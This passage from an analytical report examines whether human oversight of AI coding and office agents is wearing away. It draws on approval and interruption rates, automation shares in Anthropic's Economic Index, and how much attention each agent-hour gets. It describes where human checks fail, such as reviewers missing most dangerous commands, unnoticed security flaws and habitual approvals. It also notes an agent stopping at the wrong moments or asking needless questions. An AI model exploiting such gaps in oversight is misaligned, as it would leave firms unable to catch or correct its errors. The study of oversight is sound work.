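People usually get better at things they do often, so a developer who has used an agent for a year may know where it tends to go wrong and look there first. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed described a "sense of familiarity" with what the agent gets wrong and what it nearly always gets right. Passi and Singh also think that running into failures can give users a more realistic picture of an agent.

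Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorize as a long plan unfolds. That makes agents harder to supervise, but practice could still help. Their second answer, that agents are changing too fast for people to keep up, is stronger, because what someone learns about one model's mistakes may be out of date when the next model arrives.

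I think a remark of Bainbridge's does more to settle when each side is right.

She held that people develop working knowledge only by using it and getting feedback on whether it worked. Reviewers can learn from bad approvals that break the tests within minutes, but when the problems come to light two years later, or never, reviewers see only a long run of apparent successes and learn to keep approving.

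If human control is wearing away, reviewers should catch a smaller share of errors as a session goes on and as months pass. If reviewers learn from experience, detection may still drop late in a long session from fatigue, but it should improve from month to month. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that paid testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A drop within a session fits both views. The testers also missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were fresh, so most of the failure did not come from a decline during the session.

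Both sides expect people to intervene less often, so the test, as with the override rate, is whether they stop real errors. Suppose 100 of an agent's 1,000 actions are wrong, and two new supervisors each stop 150 actions, 60 of them wrong. A year later, each stops only 80. The first has learned what to look for, and 75 of those 80 actions are wrong, while the second has stopped paying attention and catches only 30 wrong ones. Among Anthropic's own staff, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Those figures don't show whether the staff got better at spotting errors or paid less attention. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans and only 3% of permission prompts, which suggests that they save their attention for bigger decisions but doesn't show whether they reject the right plans.

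*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) provides the most useful evidence on changes over months. It covers 400 people who each reviewed at least ten agent-written code changes in open-source projects during about seven months of 2025. The overall approval rate for these changes rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half, while approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell. Comments on specific lines of code also became rarer. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation.

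But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, because reviewers would find fewer faults to write about. The main agents all received updates during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality. Open-source reviewers may also behave differently from a firm's employees. To separate habit from justified trust, a researcher would have to plant known errors in code that the same people review at the start and end of a year.

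## The view that control is moving from approval to monitoring

People can approve fewer of an agent's actions and still supervise it just as closely. A new user may check every step because they don't yet know where the agent tends to go wrong. After a few hundred sessions, they may let it run, watch the output and interrupt when something looks wrong. If so, counting approvals would understate how much oversight a firm's most experienced users provide.

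People who hold this view can accept that approving prompts becomes a habit and that firms have good commercial reasons to stay in control. They expect firms to move from approving each action beforehand to monitoring the agent while it works. Their main evidence is Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy.

### What Anthropic found

Anthropic's researchers had two sources of data. Only Claude Code let them follow a session from start to finish and see when a person interrupted, but nearly all the work done in it is programming. The other source, 998,481 tool calls from the public API, covers thousands of customers and many kinds of agent.

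The central finding is that Claude Code users both auto-approve and interrupt more often as they gain experience. Use of full auto-approve rose from about 20% of sessions among people with fewer than 50 sessions to over 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns among people with around ten sessions to about 9% among more experienced users, whereas they should have fallen if people had simply stopped paying attention. Anthropic concludes that users change how they supervise. Beginners approve each action beforehand, so they rarely need to stop the agent halfway, while experienced users let it work and step in when it needs redirecting.

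On the public API, a person appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical as the steps multiply, and that complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, though it can't see how experienced an API customer is. It calls this pattern similar to the one in Claude Code, but the API data match only half of that pattern. They show less human involvement in harder work but don't measure how often people step in, so they are equally consistent with the view that control is wearing away.

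Of all the API calls, 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval. A person appeared to be in the loop in some way for 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The figures for human involvement are upper bounds because the Claude model that labelled the calls sometimes mistook text written by a person for human involvement. Such text often appears where nobody is supervising, as when an agent moderates forum comments. The model was nearly always right when it labelled a call as having no person involved. The figures are upper bounds only on the involvement visible in Anthropic's records, which don't include later review in a customer's other systems.

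The percentages are also shares of tool calls, not of deployments. Suppose nine firms each have an agent that issues one refund in a single call with nobody watching, and a tenth has a coding agent that makes 91 calls while an engineer watches. A person is in the loop for 91% of the calls but at only one of the ten firms. This matters for Anthropic's sample because software engineering makes up nearly half of the calls.

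Even 0.8% of the sample is about 8,000 calls. A reversible action can also do lasting damage if nobody notices it in time, so the low figure is reassuring only for firms that monitor their agents.

### How long agents run, and how long they could

Between early autumn 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The median stayed at about 45 seconds, and nearly every other percentile below the 99th also stayed about the same, so the growth comes from a very small part of what people do with the product.

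After mid-January the figure fell, and elsewhere in the study Anthropic puts it at about 42 minutes. The number of Claude Code users doubled between January and mid-February, and the new users may have used it differently. People also returned from the holidays and may have moved from hobby projects to more tightly defined work. Anthropic thinks both probably contributed, along with causes it hasn't identified. If a change in who uses the product can lower the figure without anyone trusting their agent less, such a change could also have contributed to the earlier rise.

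Anthropic uses these numbers to argue that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give models less freedom than they can handle. The long turns grew steadily instead of jumping with each new release, which suggests that people were giving the same models more room. Anthropic also cites METR, which tests AI models and estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. Anthropic acknowledges that this isn't directly comparable with 42 minutes, because METR's figure is how long a person would need, not how long the model runs. METR also tests models in an idealized setting where mistakes have no consequences.

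The success rate is a bigger problem for the argument. A manager whose agent fails at half of its five-hour tasks has good reason to assign shorter ones, particularly if the agent can't tell which ones it failed. How much freedom a model "can handle" depends on how many failures the firm will accept, so much of the overhang may be ordinary caution. The idea of an overhang also suits companies that want customers to use more AI. *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, published by The Decoder, noted that Microsoft's chief executive and OpenAI promote a similar account.

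More recent data suggest that the gap has widened. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) examines a separate collection of coding sessions that runs to September 2026. The 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code lasted 55 minutes, while the METR estimate that the paper compares it with had by then reached 12 hours, again at a 50% success rate.

### Autonomy as a joint product

Anthropic argues that the model, the user and the product together determine how independently an agent works.

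Claude Code also contributes to oversight by pausing for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic trains for this by putting the model in ambiguous situations and rewarding it for pausing instead of assuming. When Claude stopped itself, the most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), clarify a vague request (13%), request missing credentials or access (12%) and get approval before acting (11%).

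Some of those stops have little to do with oversight, since an agent without a password has to stop whether or not it is uncertain. Anthropic also warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

Baumann and colleagues' data give much less reason to rely on the agent to ask for clarification. In their sessions, Claude Code did so in only about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code the agent wrote. Anthropic found the opposite on complex tasks, where Claude Code asked more often than users interrupted. Part of the difference may come from what each team counted as a question, and the samples are also very different. Baumann and colleagues collected almost 18,000 sessions, about 69% from Claude Code, from developers who chose to publish their logs through a tool called Entire. About 16% of the sessions came from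 Entire's own code repository. But the study is one of the few checks on Anthropic's figures that doesn't depend on Anthropic's private data.

Users affect oversight by changing settings, choosing tasks and deciding when to step in, while the product affects it through its defaults and controls. When Anthropic did the study, Claude Code required approval by default, so some of the rise in auto-approve may just be users setting up the product to their liking. In August 2026, Anthropic made an automated reviewer the default on several of its plans. A session without approval prompts therefore no longer shows that the user chose to remove them, and a future rise in such sessions could come entirely from the new default.

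A firm therefore can't tell from model tests alone how freely an agent will act in its systems. It also has to check its own settings and how its staff use them, and check again whenever the vendor changes a default.

### Rules for approval or rules for intervention

Anthropic advises governments to ask whether people are "in a position to effectively monitor and intervene", rather than require a person to approve every action an agent takes. It also wants product developers to give users a trustworthy view of what an agent is doing and a simple way to redirect it.

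Anthropic has a commercial interest in this advice. Its evidence shows that experienced users of one coding product approve fewer steps, but not that a bank should let its payments agent work the same way.

A rule that employees must be able to intervene is also harder to enforce than a rule that they must approve each action. An inspector can check whether every payment has an approval next to it. To find out whether an employee could have stopped a bad payment, the inspector would need to know what the employee could see, whether they understood it and how long they had. A firm could satisfy a loosely written monitoring rule with a dashboard that nobody looks at, though that is no reason to keep approvals that employees give without checking.

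The 2026 Singapore Consensus offers a more specific alternative. Its companion report on agents, which came out of a May 2026 meeting of researchers, companies and government bodies, recommends that people make the decisions at defined points. Firms would choose those points according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. At other points, people could monitor the agent, review its work in batches or use other AI systems to help. The firm would relax the approval requirements as an agent proves reliable, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default." For example, a firm might require approval for every refund at first, then only for refunds above $500 once the agent has handled a thousand correctly. It might always require approval for deleting customer records, however well the agent performs.

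The same report says that the means of stopping an agent should work outside the agent's own reasoning, and that whoever controls the environment should be able to halt the agent and reverse what it has done. Monitoring depends heavily on being able to reverse actions, because someone who is watching often sees an action only after it has happened, too late to prevent it as someone approving it beforehand could.

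The Consensus is a set of recommendations. It cites Anthropic's study for the claim that control is changing form and adds no independent evidence. Some evidence also suggests that people don't grant autonomy in the way the Consensus recommends. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about how much autonomy they gave their agents in 11 kinds of work, including documentation, testing and security. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in their answers, and differences between kinds of work only about 2%. If developers were matching autonomy to risk, the kind of work would probably matter more. But the kind of work is a crude measure of risk, and the remaining 70% of the variation may include adjustments that each developer makes from one activity to another.

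### Whether interruptions show that people are monitoring

The claim that monitoring is replacing approval depends on the rise in interruptions from 5% to 9%. Without that rise, Anthropic's study would show only that experienced users approve less.

One problem is that Anthropic plots auto-approve and interruptions separately, so the people who turn off the prompts may not be the ones who interrupt. Suppose experienced users auto-approve 40% of their sessions, and interrupt 3% of turns in those sessions and 13% in the rest. If both kinds of session have the same number of turns on average, the overall rate is 9%, as in the study. Yet in the auto-approved sessions, experienced users would be interrupting less often than beginners do. Ruling this out would require the interruption rate for auto-approved sessions alone.

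Even if the same people do both, they may interrupt more often because their turns contain more work. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of Claude Code sessions, found that each prompt from a novice typically set off about five actions and each prompt from an expert about 12. If a person has a 1% chance of interrupting after any given action, they will interrupt about 5% of five-action turns and about 11% of 12-action turns. On those assumptions, a rise to 9% would mean slightly fewer interruptions per action. The comparison is rough because the study rated people on how well they knew the task, not on how many sessions they had completed, but it shows why interruptions per turn are a poor measure of attention.

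Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, where the agent makes more mistakes and needs more help, as Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote. Its later study makes this more plausible, since the estimated value of the average session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026. These estimates are based on comparisons with freelance job postings and cover all users together, so they don't show that the same people moved on to harder tasks.

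The users who reach 750 sessions may also be unusual. Anthropic's curves cover only people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and it published them five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have been quick to auto-approve and to interrupt from their first week. Following the same people from their tenth session to their 750th would show whether experience changed their behavior.

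In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to provide missing technical context or corrections, at 32%. Another 17% came when Claude was slow, hanging or excessive. In 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone, in another 7% they wanted to do the next step themselves, and in 5% they had changed their mind about what they wanted. If the same mix holds for experienced users, about 3% of their turns end because a person supplied context or a correction, which is still real supervision but much less than the 9% interruption rate suggests.

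Some interruptions also resemble approval decisions. Baumann and colleagues found that 14.7% of user interruptions came when an agent had just finished a plan and was about to carry it out, although that step makes up only 0.1% of all tool calls. A user who stops the agent there is rejecting its plan, which is closer to refusing permission than to monitoring its work.

Survey results are mixed. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 57% of developers said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. Their most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%) or changed more than they had asked (51%). Only about a third mentioned a risky or destructive command. These developers seem to watch mainly for work that is going in the wrong direction. That is sensible, but it may not protect a firm from a single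 command that deletes a database.

In another survey of software practitioners, *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 40.2% said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. Dhanorkar and colleagues found four forms of oversight work among developers, and only one, real-time monitoring, happens while the agent is working. People may also overstate how closely they watch agents, since few professionals like to admit to not watching closely.

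Wu and colleagues also found no sign that developers who gave their agents more freedom compensated with other controls. In 48 of 77 comparisons, developers who granted more autonomy were also more likely to approve actions without close review. None of 110 comparisons showed a reliable link between autonomy and the use of safeguards. The developers who grant the most autonomy might still monitor the output more closely in place of approving actions, which would fit this view. But if they were deliberately replacing one form of control with another, one would expect some link between autonomy and safeguards.

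The view has more support if monitoring includes what people do as soon as the agent stops. Baumann and colleagues found that users pushed back in about 46% of their prompts, by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. That is roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it. The figure is approximate because an AI model labelled the prompts, and on a test set it agreed with human labels only 79% of the time about whether a prompt was pushback. The median turn lasted about 20 seconds, so a correction at the end of a turn usually comes almost as quickly as an interruption would. Developers in these sessions were still paying attention. Their rates of interruption and pushback stayed fairly stable from January to September 2026, while the share of sessions in which the agent wrote nearly all the code rose from under 20% to over 50%.

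But users who step in often don't necessarily catch the errors that matter. Users pushed back about equally often however much of the code the agent had written. Yet when the agent wrote nearly all of it, an automated scanner found 0.47 new security flaws per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 when people wrote everything themselves. The projects may have differed in other ways, and a single type of flaw accounts for a third of the scanner's findings. Still, the topics that drew the most pushback suggest why users might miss security flaws. Work on the visible parts of applications was one of the two topics with the highest rate, at 74%. A misplaced button is obvious when the page loads, but a user can test a feature, find that it works and never notice that it lets an attacker run commands on the server.

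## Whether firms are moving from assisted to automated work

Interruptions show how people supervise an agent during a task, but not how much of the task they hand over. Someone drafting a supplier contract can work through it with an AI clause by clause, or hand over the whole task and collect the result. If firms were handing over more whole tasks, fewer people would be able to notice a mistake while the AI was making it.

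Anthropic has tried to measure this since February 2025 in its Economic Index, a series of reports on what people use Claude for. The reports also cover how much of that use is augmentation, where people work back and forth with Claude, and how much is automation, where they hand the task over.

### How the Index sorts conversations

*Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (Handa, Tamkin and colleagues, 2025) sorted conversations from Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat product, into five patterns. Later editions have kept this method.

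Two of the patterns count as automation. In a directive conversation, the person hands over a complete task with little interaction, such as putting a technical document into a particular format. Many of these conversations were about business emails or geometry problems. In a feedback loop, the person tries Claude's answer and reports what happened, for example by pasting in each new error from a script Claude is fixing. Most feedback loops were about code.

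The other three patterns count as augmentation. In task iteration, a person and Claude improve something together, as when someone asks for a marketing strategy and then for concrete metrics. In learning, the person wants an explanation, for example of how neural networks work. In validation, the person asks Claude to check work they have already done, such as a database query.

As in Anthropic's study of agents, a Claude model assigns each conversation to a pattern. Handa and colleagues checked the method against human labels but still expected some errors.

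Some conversations could reasonably go in either group. As an example of a feedback loop, Anthropic's June 2026 edition describes someone who asks Claude to edit an email and then to make it more casual. This counts as automation, while asking for a marketing strategy and then for some metrics counts as augmentation, even though in both cases a person reads a draft and asks for a change.

Outside researchers have got very different results by classifying automation and augmentation differently. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) used the Index's public data on 3,364 task-level patterns but counted feedback loops, which made up 32.5% of the total, as augmentation. It reported 78.7% augmentation and 21.3% automation, and took this as evidence against the idea that AI replaces workers. Anthropic counts feedback loops as automation, which would raise the automation share in the same data to 53.8%.

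*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) keeps Anthropic's grouping of conversations into augmented and automated, but gives each task a single label based on the larger group. One task was labeled augmentation because 48.23% of its conversations were augmented and 47.87% were automated. A count of tasks by label doesn't show that these conversations were almost evenly split.

Augmentation also includes conversations in which people are learning, so a high augmentation share doesn't mean that most people are working alongside the AI and checking what it does. If an employee asks how neural networks work, for example, Claude isn't doing a task that anyone needs to supervise. Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index report 5* (2026), a set of notes on the March 2026 edition, puts learning at 21.3% of conversations among newer Claude.ai users and 24.7% among those who had signed up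 at least six months earlier. Augmentation as a whole was 53%, so at least two fifths of it consisted of people asking for explanations.

### What happened between 2025 and 2026

The main results are as follows.

| Edition | Period of the data | Augmentation, Claude.ai | Automation, Claude.ai | Automation, API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | December 2024 to January 2025 | 57% | 43% | Not measured |
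| September 2025 | August 2025 | 47% | 49% | 77% |
| January 2026 | November 2025 | 52% | 45% | About 75% |
| March 2026 | February 2026 | 53% | 44% | Lower than in November |

The table omits an edition based on data from February and March 2025, and the June 2026 edition, which gives no overall split in its main text. The June edition was the latest as of mid-November, when Anthropic's web page for the Index still listed June 26 as its last update.

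The September 2025 edition of *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) was the first to find more automation than augmentation on Claude.ai. Directive conversations had risen from 27% to 39% in eight months. Appel, McCrory and colleagues suggested that better models needed fewer corrections or that people had become more confident about delegating, but noted that the mix of users might also have changed. Requests to write new code had doubled as a share of use while requests to fix errors had fallen, which fits the idea that people were getting what they wanted on the first attempt.

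Three months later, augmentation was ahead again and directive conversations were down to 32%, according to the January edition, *Economic primitives* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic suggested that new features such as file creation and memory had encouraged people to collaborate. It still thought the underlying trend was towards automation, since automation's share remained higher than at the start of 2025.

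Part of this rise and fall may come from a change in the model that labelled the conversations. Anthropic switched from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 for the August data. When Appel and colleagues relabelled the August conversations with the older model, they got 45% automation instead of 49%. Directive use had still risen significantly, but the size of the increase depended on which model did the labelling. If about 4% of conversations again fitted no pattern, the older model would have put augmentation at about 51%, and automation would never have overtaken it.

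Anthropic changed the labeller again for the November data, to Sonnet 4.5. The reported fall in automation, from 49% to 45%, is the same size as the difference between two labellers on the August data. Anthropic says that such effects tend to be modest, but the change it was trying to measure was also modest. It also notes that the shift towards augmentation appeared across many occupations. A real change in how people worked would produce that pattern, but so would a new labeller that classified conversations slightly differently. Running the August conversations through Sonnet 4.5 would show which explanation is right.

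Over the longer period, automation on Claude.ai rose by only about three points in 13 months, although the models improved a great deal. Anthropic later restated the first report's result as 56% augmentation and 41% automation, apparently to allow for conversations that fit none of the patterns. For February 2026, PPC Land, a marketing news site, puts augmentation at 53%, and Business Data Solutions puts automation at 44%. Chat users have not switched in large numbers to handing over whole tasks.

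The totals also don't show a change that matters for supervision. Between January and August 2025, directive use rose by 12 points but automation by only about eight, which means feedback loops became less common. In a feedback loop, a person runs the code, sees the error and reports it to Claude. A coding agent runs the code and reads the error itself, so it doesn't need someone to relay it. Both arrangements count as automation, so the automation share wouldn't change if a programmer went from seeing every error to seeing none.

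### What the API shows about firms

Most of the Claude.ai data isn't about firms. Handa and colleagues left out business plans, and later editions sampled accounts meant for individuals. In November 2025, 46% of Claude.ai conversations were for work, and the rest were personal or for school. On the API, 74% of use was for work. The API figures are therefore the better guide to what firms do, although individual developers also use the API.

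Firms' use of Claude through the API is mostly automated. Appel and colleagues put the automated share at 77% in August 2025, and it was still about three quarters in November. Directive requests alone made up 64% of API use in November, twice their share on Claude.ai.

The high percentage follows partly from how an API works. Suppose a wholesaler writes a program that sends Claude 500 invoices one at a time and requests the total on each. The program can't discuss the invoices with Claude or suggest a different approach, so nearly every request will look directive. The percentage shows that firms use the API for work that suits a program, but not whether an employee used to do that work with more care, or whether anyone did it before.

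The change in the API share is even harder to determine. The March edition, *Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), reports that automation on the API "decreased sharply" between November and February, but its summary says that augmentation there increased only slightly. Both can be true only if many more API records fitted neither group, which would suggest that the new traffic was harder to label.

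That traffic had changed a lot because Claude Code had come to make up a large share of it. Claude Code splits a coding job into many small API calls, which Anthropic can't link together, so it labels each one separately. If an agent runs a test and sends the result back to the model, that exchange on its own may look like a person asking for a revision, so an agent working alone could be counted as augmentation. Anthropic doesn't give this as the reason for the fall, but it would explain why measured automation dropped as more work moved to agents.

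Other evidence from February points towards more automation. Sales outreach, including researching potential customers and drafting cold emails, at least doubled its share of API work in three months, as did market work such as monitoring positions and proposing investments. Anthropic also says coding is moving from collaborative use on Claude.ai to more automated use on the API. If that is right, firms may be automating more by switching products, even if people use each product much as before.

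### How a changing mix can hide the trend

An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 52% of chat use is augmented and 25% of API use is. If *w* is the API's share of all traffic, then

overall augmentation = (1 − *w*) × 52% + *w* × 25%.

When the API carries 20% of the traffic, overall augmentation is 46.6%. If its share rises to 60%, overall augmentation falls to 35.8%, and the AI does more of the work without back-and-forth, even though nobody has changed how they use the chat product or the API.

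The overall figure can fall even while augmentation rises in both channels. If augmentation rose by one point in each, to 53% in chat and 26% on the API, while the API's share of traffic grew from 20% to 30%, overall augmentation would drop from 46.6% to 44.9%. Someone who looked only at the two channels would report that people were collaborating more.

This could have happened in early 2026, when Anthropic reported slightly more augmentation in both channels while coding moved to the API. The samples for the January and March editions can't show whether it did. Anthropic took a million records from each channel regardless of how much traffic each carried, so the samples give no value for *w*.

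It also isn't obvious what *w* should count. Counting API records gives extra weight to coding jobs that make many small calls, and the same problem affects the tool-call percentages in Anthropic's study of agents. Weighting by time saved or money spent could produce a different overall trend. A firm that wants to know whether its own work is becoming more automated should probably count finished tasks, such as contracts signed or bugs fixed, and record how much a person took part in each.

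### The same work in a chat and in an agent

The June 2026 edition gets around part of this problem by comparing products directly. It analyzes whole Claude Code sessions and adds Cowork, an agent product for general office work, which it groups with chat. It compares how much AI autonomy each product involves, rather than relying only on the two groups. Anthropic defines AI autonomy as how far Claude decides things for itself, and a model rates each conversation from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Translating a document scores low because the text largely determines the answer, while building a website scores high because it requires many choices.

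Autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork, and it was higher for 26 of the 31 kinds of output compared. About a third of the difference arose because people used Claude Code for a different mix of outputs. The rest, roughly 0.25 points, arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when making the same kind of output. For scripts and code snippets, the difference was 0.53 points.

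The median chat or Cowork conversation that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session for similar requests had a single human prompt.

The difference of 0.37 between products, on a scale that spans four points, is more than ten times the change within one product over three months. According to Business Data Solutions, the average autonomy rating on Claude.ai rose from 3.38 to 3.41 between November 2025 and February 2026. The comparison is only rough, because Claude makes these ratings too and Anthropic warns against treating them as exact.

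Claude Code users also choose Opus, the most capable of the models compared, more often. It ran 54% of Claude Code sessions but only 10% of chat and Cowork conversations. Anthropic therefore compared conversations that used the same model. Among those that ran on Sonnet, the gap was still 0.26 points. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model.

Differences between the users of the two products could also explain that result. Someone who writes blog posts in a coding tool is probably a programmer who is used to automating things, and might write short, complete instructions in any product. Comparing the same person's use of both products would be a better test. Anthropic may be able to do this, since for a survey in the same edition it linked about 9,700 respondents to samples of their sessions across its products.

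The number of prompts is also a poor measure of how much thought a person put in. A writer might spend an hour on notes and a style guide, tell Claude Code in one prompt to use them, and then rewrite half of the post in a text editor. The log would contain only that prompt. Another writer might use the 13 rounds in chat to keep changing the headline without checking any facts.

The comparison groups Cowork with chat, but Cowork can also work by itself for long periods, so the gap between a chat-only product and Claude Code may be wider than 0.37. Even so, this is the best evidence in the series that a firm can automate more of its work by giving staff a different tool. It fits Anthropic's earlier argument that the product helps determine how independently an agent works.

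### Why automation isn't the same as losing control

Suppose the wholesaler with the 500 invoices has a clerk compare each total with the purchase order before paying, and its payment system rejects any amount that doesn't match. A manager at the same firm revises a supplier contract in a chat with Claude. She adjusts the tone over 13 rounds and signs without noticing that Claude changed the liability clause in round four. The Index would record 500 automated requests and one augmented conversation, even though the firm has good control over the invoices and almost none over the contract.

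Anthropic's data would not show the clerk's check or the manager's signature. Handa and colleagues think the true share of augmentation may be higher than reported because people may edit Claude's work outside the chat. They also point out that automating a simple task can support people's work when the task is part of a larger process that people direct.

More automated use can involve less autonomy for the AI. Anthropic gives the example of translating a paragraph into French, which is highly automated but leaves Claude little to decide. In November 2025, API use was much more automated than Claude.ai use, but Claude.ai users gave the AI more autonomy on average. Which of the two looks riskier therefore depends on whether loss of control is judged by automation or by autonomy.

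Neither measure covers what an agent can damage. A request to delete every customer account that has been inactive for two years is directive and needs little judgement, much like the translation. But if the agent misreads a date, the firm could lose thousands of records. The agent's permission scope and a backup protect the firm, but neither would appear in the wording of the request. In Claude Code, someone could give the same directive prompt and either approve every edit or turn on auto-approve.

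Automated work that nobody checks is some cause for concern. In the November data, Claude rated its own work as successful in 67% of Claude.ai conversations but only 49% of API records. Anthropic suggests that the gap arises because people in a conversation can clarify what they want and correct mistakes. Part of the gap may be an artefact, because a single API call from the middle of a job can look like a failure even if the job later succeeds. But if the 49% is roughly right, firms are either catching a lot of bad output after the API returns it or accepting it, and the Index data don't show which.

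Experience seems to make chat users delegate less. Business Data Solutions reports that 29.4% of conversations were directive among people who had signed up at least six months earlier, compared with 38.1% among newer users. The experienced group iterated more and succeeded more often. Anthropic says this counts against its earlier guess that automated use was typical of more sophisticated users. The pattern is different in Claude Code, where experienced users turn on auto-approve more often.

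One explanation is that people learn what each product is good for, so they refine answers in chat and hand over jobs to an agent. Another is that the groups contain different people, since early users tend to be more technical and people who got poor results may have left before Anthropic took its sample. The experienced users' advantage in success shrank from about five points to about three when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrowly defined task, so differences in their tasks explain some of the advantage.

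The June survey offers some evidence on whether people who hand work over to AI will lose the skills to supervise it. The share of respondents who said they learned more with AI was about the same however much they automated. Those who automated more were also more likely to say that AI was making their skills more valuable. These are self-assessments from one point in time, and people may not notice their own skills fading. Anthropic acknowledges that the results don't rule out skill erosion.

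### What the series can settle

The Index shows reasonably clearly that individual users of Claude.ai did not move to wholesale delegation between early 2025 and early 2026, even allowing for the changes of labeller, and that people delegate more when they use Claude Code, including for the same kinds of output. Claims that AI use is simply becoming more automated, or that most people still collaborate with AI, should therefore specify the product.

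To measure the trend among firms, Anthropic would have to label old and new samples with the same model, publish how much traffic each channel carries, and group API calls that belong to the same job. The June edition begins to address this by sampling continuously and including Claude Code sessions. Data on what happened to the output would be harder to get, because only customers have it.

Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often involved reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. Such reorganization may also change who checks the work and when. However, the companies are all Anthropic customers, and people with successful projects may be more willing to talk about them.

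The most detailed case is Anthropic. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the company's interactive AI agents worked six hours for every hour its employees did. Reading everything their agents produced would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees have responded by doing what the study calls "meta-work", which includes monitoring agents and building tools that make the agents' work visible.

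Most firms are probably different, since they don't make the agents or employ so many people who know how they work. Even so, the case shows that counts of automated work can include work meant to give people more control. If an employee has Claude Code build one of these monitoring tools from a single prompt, for example, the session counts as automation.

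## Whether people follow the work they hand to agents

A person who hands an agent a whole task can still supervise it by agreeing on a plan, checking in while the agent works, or reviewing the result. All of these take time. As tasks get longer and several agents run at once, people have less time to supervise each hour of agent work.

### How much agent work people take on

*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) compares usage of Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work, across three groups: individual account holders, people at outside organizations with business accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. OpenAI published these figures about its own product, and all six authors worked for the company, two of them as paid contractors.

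In the week before June 11, 2026, 67.4% of organizational users and 63.9% of individual users never ran two agents at once. Most of the other organizational users never ran more than two. At OpenAI, only 10.7% of workers kept to one agent at a time, and 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point in the week.

These figures are weekly peaks, and two agents counted as concurrent if they overlapped for more than 30 seconds. Someone who ran five agents for a minute on Tuesday therefore counts the same as someone who ran five all week. Johnston and colleagues describe OpenAI's heavy users as managing a team of agents and reviewing its work, but the data measure only whether the agents ran at the same time, not how carefully anyone reviewed the output.

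OpenAI is also an unusual workplace because its staff have no usage limits, know the models well and attend Codex training sessions. Outside OpenAI, only 17.3% of active organizational users had used Codex in the previous four weeks. In June 2026, it was still rare in most of these organizations for one person to supervise many Codex agents.

Tasks have also grown longer, at least among individual users. The share of these users who sent at least one request that would take an experienced person eight hours or more rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% by May 2026. For tasks of an hour or more, the share rose from 35.4% to 70.2%.

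A small OpenAI model estimated these times from the text of the requests. On 1,000 competitive programming problems, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. This suggests the model can roughly rank tasks by length, but such problems rarely take anyone a full day, so the test provides little evidence of its accuracy around the eight-hour mark.

The share of people who send at least one day-long task also depends on how many requests they send. Suppose each request has a 1% chance of being a day-long task. Someone who sends two requests in a month has about a 2% chance of sending at least one, while someone who sends 30 has about a 26% chance. Heavier use could therefore explain part of the rise, though in this example it would explain all of it only if people sent 15 times as many requests. The sample excludes business accounts and people who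 don't let OpenAI train on their data, so it can't show how fast tasks grew inside firms.

### The minutes available for each agent-hour

On June 11, the median OpenAI employee had agents running for a total of 2.5 hours. At the 99th percentile, the total was about 71 hours a day, up nearly 88% since early April. The total can exceed 24 hours because it adds together the hours of agents that run at the same time.

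If someone spends a whole eight-hour day on supervision, then

minutes of attention per agent-hour = 480 ÷ agent-hours that day.

For someone running 71 agent-hours a day, this gives 6.8 minutes per agent-hour, before subtracting time for meetings, email and writing instructions. The median employee has 192 minutes per agent-hour, and could watch everything their agents do with most of the day left. The heaviest users can't come close to watching everything, and if their agents run evenly around the clock, two thirds of the work happens outside the eight-hour working day.

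People can't read a coding agent's output as fast as the agent produces it. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements of coding agents that produce about 34 to 47 tokens (word fragments) per second, while an average adult reads about five. An hour of uninterrupted output would therefore take between six and nine hours to read.

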